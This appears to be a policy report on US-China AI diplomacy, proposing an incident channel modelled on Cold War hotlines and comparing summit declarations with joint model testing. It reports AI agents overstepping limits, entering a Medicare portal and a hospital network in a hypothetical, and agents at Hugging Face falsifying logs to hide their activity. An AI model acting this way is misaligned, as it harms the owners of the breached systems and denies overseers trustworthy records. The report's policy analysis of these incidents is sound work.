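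These statements may be compatible. VOA reports that at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and a deal between two presidents need not be globalist. Chinese officials would still have reason to wonder how long the new position will last.

The opening questions about acts, visibility and costs give the following results.

| Result | Act and actor | Can the other side see it? | Cost of failure |
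|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear statement, 2024** | People keep control of the decision; no office or procedure | No | Embarrassment if a breach leaks |
| **AI dialogue, September 2026** | The governments hold an exchange by or in November; no office | Yes | Some embarrassment over a missed date |
| **Incident channel, September 2026** | The governments set it up; no office or date | Yes, once it exists | Almost none without a deadline |
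| **Military memorandum, September 2026** | The two militaries conclude it "as soon as possible" | Yes, once they sign | Little, because the deadline is vague |
| **Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026** | A human takes part; the scope varies | No | Little, because no text exists |
| **Joint guardrails, November 2026** | The two presidents agree on something later | Not yet | None yet |

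The dialogue is the easiest agreement to verify, because each government knows whether the other's officials attended. But attendance is weak evidence of restraint, since a government that planned to race ahead on AI would also attend, if only to learn what worries its rival. Once the channel works, governments' use of it could provide stronger evidence, because failing to warn of a serious accident would give a rival reason to suspect an attack.

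### Why the governments distrust each other

Some American suspicion comes from earlier negotiations. The Los Angeles Times reports a belief in Washington that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cyber agreement with Obama put American companies at a disadvantage. In this view, Beijing obtains concessions by saying that it is behind. For this reason, Remler wants any AI diplomacy tied to American national interests.

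In April 2026 a White House memo also accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a more advanced one. The memo said distillation can strip out safeguards, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. An official who takes this seriously will hesitate to show Chinese testers exactly how an American safeguard works.

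Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another US think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that many people in American AI circles can't believe China is uninterested in building AI as capable as a person. They wonder whether its emphasis on practical applications hides a secret programme. According to the newspaper, most insiders think the emphasis is genuine. Beijing can't easily prove that it is.

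Chinese observers are suspicious too. Before the Washington summit, state media and commentators argued that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reports. They predicted that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway, and the US Commerce Department did so on November 16, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. This doesn't prove that the commentators were right about the motive for the talks.

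Warnings about AI have made both sides more suspicious. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump called fears that AI threatens human survival a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Both governments later moved towards cooperation, but a new warning from a company in either country could provoke the same reaction.

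The two governments disagree even about the meaning of wording they share. In September both called for a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said fairness includes not seeking a unilateral absolute advantage, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In his CNBC interview, Bessent said American AI laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An American lead large enough to satisfy Bessent might be unfair by Wang's definition.

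### Chips and safety talks

The November rules target smuggling and the renting of computing power from third-country data centres full of advanced American-designed chips, both ways around the earlier controls, as an AFP story explains in The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China also had export controls of its own to use, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end later that month.

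In Geneva, export controls had pushed the discussion away from safety. In Shenzhen, the leaders met despite the new rules, and in its readout China still promised more cooperation on AI, so the controls do not always prevent talks. They may still have limited what Beijing was willing to offer. The vague results could reflect this, or the two governments may not have prepared anything more specific.

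The controls could even have encouraged Beijing to be friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a spiral of new export controls, and that Trump was Xi's best option. If so, Beijing had a reason to support general statements about AI safety even if it intended no restraint, because they required little of it and might help it obtain chips. Roytburg had described looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests before the September summit. A Chinese statement on safety is weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions when it could also be a way to win over the president who decides on chip sales.

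American officials can argue that the controls are compatible with the talks. A rival that is far behind gains less from secretly breaking a promise, so a lead could make it safer for Washington to cooperate. Bessent also denied that competition had anything to do with the rule on human involvement. But from Beijing's point of view, an agreement that restrains both countries' AI while Washington limits only China's chips could make the American lead permanent.

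Unlike the officers who reviewed incidents at sea, Bessent has been discussing tariffs, chip sales and AI incidents with the same counterparts, who can trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. This could help if easing chip restrictions persuaded Beijing to accept firmer safety measures. But a dispute over chips could also delay the channel, even though both countries would benefit from having it during such a dispute.

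Chips may be losing their value in negotiations. In November, the Nvidia H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China tried to build its own supply. If that continues, offering more H200s would win little cooperation, and Washington would have to offer better chips, which it regards as a security risk. Trump said on November 20 that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none.

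His officials have also disagreed with each other. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line, according to KJZZ. Bessent later played down the difference. The division makes it harder for Chinese negotiators to know whether an American concession on chips would last, and so whether to make one on AI safety in return.

### After Shenzhen

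It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held a separate session in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the exchange was still due on November 17, and that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent had said the two countries would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. The two countries may therefore have counted the leaders' meeting, or a conversation between officials on the same trip, as the promised exchange. That would have met the deadline, but technical staff might not have had a chance to compare how they test models.

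Xi said in Shenzhen that the two governments had to take concrete action on what the leaders had agreed. Wu Xinbo, an international relations expert at Fudan University, told Global Times that working teams should now carry out the understandings. Progress had been slow even on trade, where the first readouts gave no starting date for tariff cuts the two governments had already negotiated.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could use the meeting to put the military understanding in writing or specify the guardrails. They would also have to deal with a trade truce that runs out on January 10, a more immediate deadline than anything they have agreed about AI.

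## What would an AI incident channel need in order to work?

Whatever Trump and Xi decide in Miami, officials still have to design the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September. They can learn from two lines between Washington and Moscow. The hotline carries messages between leaders in emergencies, while the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carry mostly routine notices between duty officers. The centers are the closer model for AI accidents because technical staff could explain most accidents without involving a president.

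### The hotline of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Leaders sent written messages by teleprinter, a machine that prints text received over a telegraph circuit. The hotline was never a red telephone, as Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* explains. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, and a radio circuit served as a backup.

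The founding *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) was short but gave each government specific tasks. Each had to keep the line working continuously, deliver messages promptly to its leader and name the agency responsible. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so the recipient translated the messages. Each government also prepared the coded tapes that the other needed to read its messages, and the embassies delivered them. If a tape made a message readable, the message almost certainly came from the other government.

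The planners of the U.S.-Soviet hotline did not want other uses to make it less effective in an emergency, according to *Hotline*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. Under the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), the two countries added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and charts. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that Washington used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The superpowers did not fight each other in either war, but they might have avoided fighting without it.

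### The risk reduction centres of 1987

In 1983 a group led by the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, help manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. In 1987 the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up two offices with a narrower role, which mainly exchange the notices required by treaties. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on a strictly nuclear role.

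The American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center is in the State Department, and its Russian counterpart is in the Ministry of Defence. Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff the American centre 24 hours a day, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). They translate incoming messages and pass them to the agencies concerned. Negotiators settle the format of each notice in advance, so the staff don't need a senior official's permission to send each one. The two centres test the line every two hours, with a person at each end.

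Treaties generate nearly all the centres' traffic. The centres exchanged 1,800 treaty messages in their first nine months, almost all under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Between 2017 and 2022, the American centre sent or received 12,892 notices under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and only 76 service and miscellaneous messages. An AI channel would have no such treaty, so its designers would have to give people another reason to use it between crises.

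The centres have some experience with computer networks, since the United States and Russia began exchanging cyber notices through them in 2013. Barack Obama used the line in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election, but he considered the interference deliberate, and the centres were not designed to handle complaints about deliberate acts. Cyber traffic has also been light. The American centre recorded 26 notices from 2017 to 2022, including those exchanged with other OSCE members.

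After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the State Department centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The message was easy to believe because the attacks were on television everywhere, and it is hard to know how Moscow would have reacted without the message.

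In 1995 Norwegian scientists gave Russia's foreign ministry timely notice that they would launch a research rocket, but the Russian government never passed it on to the defence ministry. Russia's early warning system detected the launch, and Boris Yeltsin and his top commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. This is plausible because the centre is inside the defence ministry.

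Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States and is sympathetic to the centres, concedes with Zhukov that the number of messages exchanged doesn't show that the risk of war fell, and that little public evidence links the centres to the absence of accidental escalation. But the line stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and when Russia suspended New START the following year, the centres went on exchanging test messages and notices of missile launches.

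### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China already have a line for military crises, but Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon that Washington suspected of spying crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, blames a rigid hierarchy. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

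Beijing may also have decided quickly that it did not want to talk, and no channel design can prevent that. A slow hierarchy, if that was the cause, would be easier to work around. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Chinese government is not used to routine communication without constant supervision from above. They hope that predictable, pre-agreed notices would make it more comfortable with such communication. Senior officials would decide once, in calm conditions, what their staff may send and acknowledge. China has already accepted pre-agreed notices in one area, through an agreement with Russia on missile launches.

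### What should count as an incident?

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that do severe physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The system officials discussed before the September summit could also have included warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

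These triggers would produce quite different channels. Triolo's trigger would cover an intrusion like the one in Australia, but Chan's might not if the agent only read data. Sisson's distinction will matter to leaders deciding how to respond, but a duty officer can't apply it in the first hours, when nobody knows whether someone ordered the intrusion. A usable definition would rely on facts investigators can establish early, such as which network the agent entered, whether it had permission and whether anything stopped working.

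The definition of an incident also has to keep the number of notices manageable. Swarmchasers counted 2,818 attempts to extract data from Amap, or about 256 a day. If each attempt counted as an incident, notices would arrive about 45 times as often as under New START in 2022, when the United States and Russia exchanged fewer than six a day on average. Treating all attempts by one company's agents as a single incident would solve most of this problem.

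Two reporting thresholds could accommodate both Triolo and Chan. A government might have a day to report an AI agent's confirmed entry into any type of system on an agreed list, such as hospitals, power grids and banks. It would report at once if the agent had caused serious harm or touched a military network. The list should name only types of system, because actual addresses would help attackers.

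### Who answers, and how fast?

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson wants communication to reach the two leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The channel could do both if the technical office had a fixed route to the leaders. The office also needs a route to hospitals and power companies, or a warning could fail to reach the people who need it, as Norway's did.

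Officials can respond faster if the rules separate acknowledging a message from answering it. A Chinese duty officer could then confirm receipt without admitting anything or waiting for the leadership. The deadlines below are invented to show how more substantive replies could require more senior approval.

| Reply | Deadline | Who can approve it |
|---|---|---|
| "We have received your message" | 15 minutes | Duty officer |
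| "We are investigating", with the name of a technical contact | 2 hours | Head of the office |
| What the agent did, and whether it has stopped | 24 hours | Senior official |
| Written account of the cause | 30 days | Both governments' technical teams |

No such timetable would help if automated systems attacked each other within seconds. The line could only help afterwards, when people needed to understand the attacks before ordering anything further. By then the stakes could be high, because the 2022 US nuclear posture review suggests that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear strategic attacks. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) notes that such attacks may include cyberattacks.

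Digital signatures can now replace the coded tapes of 1963, although they prove only who sent a message, not that it is true. The channel should probably carry text, because AI can imitate an official's voice and text would give each side an exact record to translate.

The officials would also have to agree on what they can keep secret. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful notice needs the times, the network addresses and the agent's current status, but not the model or an explanation of how the company spotted the problem. Companies would report more readily if the receiving government agreed not to publish their names. However, Al-Sayed warns that a system of messages between states can hide failures the developer is responsible for. Confidentiality for a fixed period, followed by publication, would partly meet both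 concerns.

The two offices could keep up routine traffic by testing the line daily, announcing risky evaluations in advance and sending a monthly summary of smaller incidents, even in months without any. Staff who exchange routine messages every week are more likely to notice an unusual one. Experts told VOA that a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would show that both governments were serious about keeping the channel open. Al-Sayed argues that agreeing on short, formatted messages would also force governments to sort out their own procedures.

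### A US agent in a Chinese hospital

The imagined hospital case from the beginning can serve as a test. Suppose an agent that a US company is evaluating leaves its test environment and, without being told to, enters the network of a Chinese hospital. It is 1 a.m. on Monday in Beijing and still Sunday in Washington.

**Detection.** At 9 a.m. the company's monitoring system flags the traffic before the hospital notices anything. An engineer stops the agent and saves its records. In a worse version, the company misses the traffic and the hospital finds the intruder first, sees American addresses and calls the police. In another, neither notices, and the agent stays in the network for weeks.

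**The company's report.** At 11 a.m. the company tells a designated US office what it knows. This is currently the weakest step. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Al-Sayed points out that US regulation is light and that some recent intrusions became known only because companies reported them voluntarily. Without a legal duty to report, the company's lawyers might want to complete an investigation first. The company might also not realise that the network is in China, or not know which office to call on a Sunday night.

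**The decision to notify.** The duty officer checks the report against the agreed thresholds. The agent has entered a hospital's network without permission, which meets a threshold, so the officer can send a first notice without asking anyone. If the rules left the decision open, several agencies would want a say, and at least one would probably prefer to wait. The officer also can't know whether a US intelligence agency is running an operation in the same network, so a first notice that flatly denied any government involvement could be false.

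**The message.** At noon the office sends a notice with agreed fields, and its Chinese counterpart acknowledges it within 15 minutes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of incident | Unauthorised access by an AI agent |
| System entered | Hospital network, city named |
| First and last known contact | 1 a.m. and 9.20 a.m., Beijing time |
| Source addresses | List attached |
| Operator and purpose | US company, named; evaluation of a new agent |
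| Government involvement | None known to this office; senior officials checking |
| Current status | Agent stopped; company searching for copies |
| Request | Preserve the hospital's records; name a technical contact |

The notice could still fail if the Chinese office didn't know how to reach the hospital or had to consult the leadership before acknowledging the notice. Translation could also cause trouble, since "agent", for instance, can mean a spy as well as a program.

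Christopher LaRoche calls an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" but found it unclear how either government would reassure the other, The Straits Times reports. Records alone would not prove that an incident was not an attack. If the company lists every machine the agent contacted and the hospital's logs match, Beijing learns that the company ran the agent, but a company working for an intelligence agency could supply the same list. The agent's original instructions would be more revealing, as would signs that it had also entered unrelated networks in other countries, including the United States. Beijing might still suspect that Washington had invented the instructions afterwards.

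The timing of the notice may be the best evidence of whether the intrusion was an accident. A government spying on the hospital would lose its access by reporting the intrusion, so it would rarely do so before anyone had noticed. Suppose Washington would send an early notice in 60 of 100 accidents and 5 of 100 spying operations. In the other 40 accidents, nobody on the American side knew in time. If Beijing initially considers an accident and spying equally likely, an early notice raises the probability of an accident to 60/65, or about 0.92. A denial after Beijing has complained would be almost no evidence either way, because Washington would deny the intrusion in both cases.

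A channel could make some misunderstandings worse if companies don't report to it reliably. With the same numbers, if the hospital finds the intruder and no notice has come, the probability of an accident falls to 40/135, or about 0.30. Washington would look guilty in the 40 accidents it knew nothing about, because silence from an office that is supposed to give warnings looks suspicious.

Early notice is also less convincing after sabotage, because an attacker who has already shut down the hospital loses little by reporting it as an accident. Beijing would therefore have to rely more on the agent's instructions and on what the company did next.

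**Containment.** The company searches for copies of the agent and cancels any passwords it obtained. The hospital blocks the listed addresses, but it may not be able to disconnect machines that patients depend on. Wiping the affected computers too soon destroys records that could show what happened. China's defensive systems might also strike back automatically at the American addresses, the kind of escalation Tianjiao Jiang fears. A warning that reaches the operators of those systems gives them a chance to hold back.

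Over the next month, technical staff from both countries follow up by comparing records and writing an agreed account, much as the US and Soviet navies did at their annual reviews. The company fixes the fault, and other developers learn about it. This could fail if Beijing publicised the case to embarrass Washington, or if the company withheld records for fear of a lawsuit. Either would make the next company slower to report an incident.

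### The Medicare portal

The Australian case shows how much slower practice was than this timetable in 2026. OpenAI's agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on June 18. The company discovered this in August and reported it to Australia on September 10, 84 days after the access, whereas the notice in the imagined case arrived after 11 hours.

Depending on which day in August OpenAI found out, discovery took 44 to 74 days, and another 10 to 40 days passed before Australia heard. Even a perfect communication line between Washington and Canberra would not have shortened the first period, because neither government had any information to send. A strict duty to report could have shortened only the second period, by at most 40 of the 84 days. Shortening the rest would have required better monitoring by the company or the portal's operators.

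Al-Sayed concludes that a channel modelled on the risk reduction centres is pointless unless states regulate AI companies and can hold them accountable. This goes a little too far, because if the victim notices an intrusion, its government can use the channel to ask about it, and the other government can then ask its companies. In the Medicare case, though, no such question preceded the company's report. Al-Sayed is right that a government can't regularly supply information that companies have no duty to give it.

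Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, proposed a policy framework in October 2026. IANS reports that it combines a secure crisis channel to China with reporting of serious failures, independent safety audits and continuous testing. Turning it into binding rules would take further action by Congress or the administration.

According to VOA, which cites Reuters, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise in July. The agents reportedly tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A form designed for one agent and one network would be inadequate for an event of this size. The first notice would have to be provisional, with updates as the company worked out which agents had gone where. The falsified logs are a more serious problem than the number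 of agents, because in the hospital case Beijing would be right to ask whether the agent could have altered the company's records. Companies would need to keep copies of their records where their agents can't change them, and both sides would have to rely more on records from the hospital and internet providers.

### Lies and unanswered calls

One objection is that a rival can lie through the channel or ignore it when it matters. China ignored calls during the balloon affair, and a state planning an attack could use a trusted channel to buy time. A false notice that an agent was "under investigation" might persuade the victim to wait while the damage spread.

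Receiving a notice should therefore never oblige a government to lower its defences. The hospital in the example can block the addresses and search its network whether or not it believes the American account. A lie then gains the attacker less time. A specific lie is also risky, because Beijing can check the company, time and purpose that Washington names against the hospital's records and what it learns elsewhere. If Beijing caught the lie, it would find the next American notice harder to believe, even if that one were true. This matters less to a government that expects a war soon, since it may not need to be believed again.

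Regular traffic makes it harder to ignore the line without being noticed. If two offices exchange test messages every day and one stops answering, the other learns within a day that something has changed, although the cause might be a technical fault. On a line reserved for emergencies, the first sign of trouble could be an unanswered call during a crisis. Daily tests would let Washington know that its message had arrived, but they would not force Chinese leaders to discuss an incident.

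An AI channel would be most useful in accidents where both governments would rather find out what happened than fight over it. In the Norwegian case, a properly routed notice would have mattered a great deal, because Russian commanders had only minutes and wanted to know the truth. A channel would matter less when relations were already good, as in September 2001, when Putin was the first foreign leader to call George W. Bush and offer help. Like the European notices of exercises, it could do little to stop a government that wanted conflict.

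## How does technical cooperation compare with summit declarations?

Outside the talks between Washington and Beijing, governments have cooperated on AI safety in two main ways. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul reaffirming their intent to use AI for good. Later that year, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested o1, a new OpenAI model. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) treat the statement as coordination, because the ministers acknowledged a common goal that each country would pursue by itself, and the testing as collaboration, because the institutes' staff did the work together.

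The test looks far more like a practical measure because it had named participants, a specific task, and a report that outsiders could examine. But the United States and Britain are allies, and a fair comparison has to consider who took part as well as what they did.

### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. A separate series of meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States also launched its own declaration on military AI. None of the eight main texts is legally binding.

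| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, 2023** | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Support shared research on the risks of frontier AI |
| **Seoul ministers, 2024** | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Guide AI towards good uses |
| **Paris, 2025** | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Make AI inclusive and sustainable |
| **New Delhi, 2026** | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Yes | Yes | Consider voluntary initiatives |
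| **US Political Declaration, 2023** | 54 states by March 2024 | Yes | No | Follow ten measures for military AI |
| **REAIM, The Hague, 2023** | Between 50 and 60 countries | Yes | Yes | Use military AI responsibly |
| **REAIM, Seoul, 2024** | More than 60 countries | Yes | No | Take 20 general actions |
| **REAIM, A Coruña, 2026** | 35 countries, later 45 | No | No | Follow 20 principles, some of them about procedures |

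The United States and China both endorsed only three of the eight.

The Bletchley Declaration focused heavily on safety, according to the US news site MeriTalk. It committed governments to very little, but more practical work followed from it than from any of the later texts. Governments at the summit backed a scientific report on AI risks, and Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at about the same time. Six months later, in Seoul, several governments agreed to connect these institutes, and the network started in November 2024. Britain had a task force on frontier AI before Bletchley, so the summit may have sped up some of this work rather than started it.

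The United States and Britain both declined to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. Britain complained that the statement was unclear about how global governance would work in practice and said too little about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against heavy regulation. Britain seems to have wanted a firmer text and the United States a weaker one, but nobody could tell this from the list of signatories.

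The New Delhi summit brought both powers back. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration appeared late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) explains that secure and trusted AI is one of the declaration's seven pillars, alongside subjects such as science and economic growth. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

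MeriTalk observes that the declaration's emphasis on voluntary, industry-led measures fits the position the Trump administration already held, so China could learn little from the American signature. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the later total of 91 endorsements and presents it as a broad global consensus, but a text that nobody has to act on can attract that many signatures without any signatory changing its plans.

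A more specific text came from Paris in November 2026. Governments and seven companies supported independent assessments of AI models and better reporting of incidents, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Nonsensitive results would go into a public directory. If it worked, the directory would at least show outsiders which companies had allowed an assessment, but the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties.

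### The military declarations

The US Political Declaration calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control" (text reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, counted 47 endorsing states. By March 2024, when the State Department invited 161 participants from 60 countries to a first plenary meeting, 54 states had endorsed it. Participants planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

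Few declarations are followed by such an extensive process. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped a year later, after the change of administration in Washington. China had never joined, so it lost nothing directly, but it could see how quickly an American government had abandoned a process that its predecessor had created and asked others to support.

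The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM meetings, so the meetings depended less on Washington. Accounts differ on whether China endorsed the first text in 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says it did. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, Reuters, 2026) says China stayed out of both earlier texts. The RSIS account is probably right, because it treats the two years separately, while Reuters covers both in one sentence.

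China refused the second text in September 2024, mainly because of its wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Two months later, Xi affirmed human control over that decision in his statement with Biden in Peru. Beijing may have wanted to make the promise only to the rival whose weapons worried it most, or it may have disliked the particular wording. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state, including China and the United States, opposed or abstained on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems, according to RSIS. A state's refusal to sign a text alongside 60 other governments is therefore a poor guide to what it will agree to with one of them.

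The third meeting took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 (41%) endorsed the outcome on the day. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes 45 countries. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on it.

REAIM (2026) was more concrete than its predecessors. It asks armed forces to keep audit trails and documentation throughout the life of an AI system, and to have mechanisms for reporting incidents and learning from them. A defence ministry either does these things or does not. But each ministry would keep its own records, and other governments would have no right to see them. The text encourages states to share information about their oversight arrangements, but only "where consistent with national security", so each government can decide how much to reveal.

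Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates' scores at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop had shown similar reluctance. Other delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, also attribute the fall in support mainly to politics, and note that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in 2024. Because the policies became more concrete at the same time as the politics changed, the number of signatures can't show which mattered more.

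The American position had hardened before the meeting in A Coruña. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had earlier supported, saying it risked creating a global regime with centralised control over the technology. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China sent an official to the meeting to explain its idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" but did not endorse the declaration either.

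The REAIM process has still produced some follow-up. The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which called for a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. The A Coruña text left out three recommendations from an expert commission that the Dutch government had set up: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS found no indication of a fourth summit. Horowitz and Kahn think the smaller powers should carry on without waiting for Washington and Beijing, partly to help armed forces learn from each other. That could make military AI safer in those countries, but it would do little to reduce misunderstandings between the United States and China.

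### Joint tests of AI models

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology ministry (DSIT). The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States; China is not a member.

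The network's members held their first joint test in November 2024. In the second, published in February 2025, they examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led that test, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists no American participant. *International joint testing exercise*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a third, larger test of AI agents. It names nine participants, and the United States is again missing although it belongs to the network.

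Singapore led the half of the third test that checked whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks, with access to about 1,200 software tools. The tasks came in nine languages, including English, Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin Chinese. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people reviewed the judgements in their own languages.

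In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases, slightly better than the overall results in other languages. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. An earlier exercise, which tested conversation rather than action, produced rates of up to 99%. The two exercises used different models and covered different topics, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. The comparison still suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry out a similar one when it has tools.

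The disagreements between judges matter more to rivals than the scores. One judging model differed from the human reviewers in about 23% of cases, and the other in about 28%. The models were usually more lenient. Suppose people pass 400 of 1,000 runs as safe and the first model disagrees with them on 230. If the model were more lenient in every disagreement, it would pass 630. Two honest institutes could then report safety rates of 40% and 63% for the same agent, only because one used human judges and the other used the model. In practice, the model would sometimes be stricter, so the gap would be smaller, but a suspicious government might still take it for cheating.

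Britain led the other half of the test, which covered hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two models through the same sets of problems, then varied one setting at a time. One model became less accurate when they made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the models could read and write produced almost no additional successes. Faults in the simulated computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the test setup may have caused some of the failures.

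The participants had presented the exercise as a study of methods, and it succeeded as one. The problems they found arose even among friendly governments that had agreed on the set-up beforehand, and the imagined exchange of 400 tasks between rivals would face them too. However, the published account does not name the models, so a Chinese official could learn from it how to run a better test but not whether any particular American model was safe.

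In 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test, compare results, get a model to perform at its best and keep proper logs. In a companion article, the Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding details that would help people build weapons. Because the guidance is public, China could adopt it without joining the network. That would make it easier for members to compare notes with Chinese testers later, although the members would have no way to know how closely those testers had followed the guidance.

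### Scientific reports

China takes part in the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit and is written by a group led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bucknall and colleagues describe the interim version of May 2024 as the work of 30 countries, including the United States and China, together with the EU and the UN. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

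The International AI Safety Report reviews published research, so no government has to reveal secrets to take part. It gives officials in different countries a common description of what AI systems can do and where scientists disagree. The interim version came out in the same month as the US-China talks in Geneva, too late to be used there. Later negotiators could refer to it as a document that both governments had helped to produce, but it does not cover what either government plans to do about the risks.

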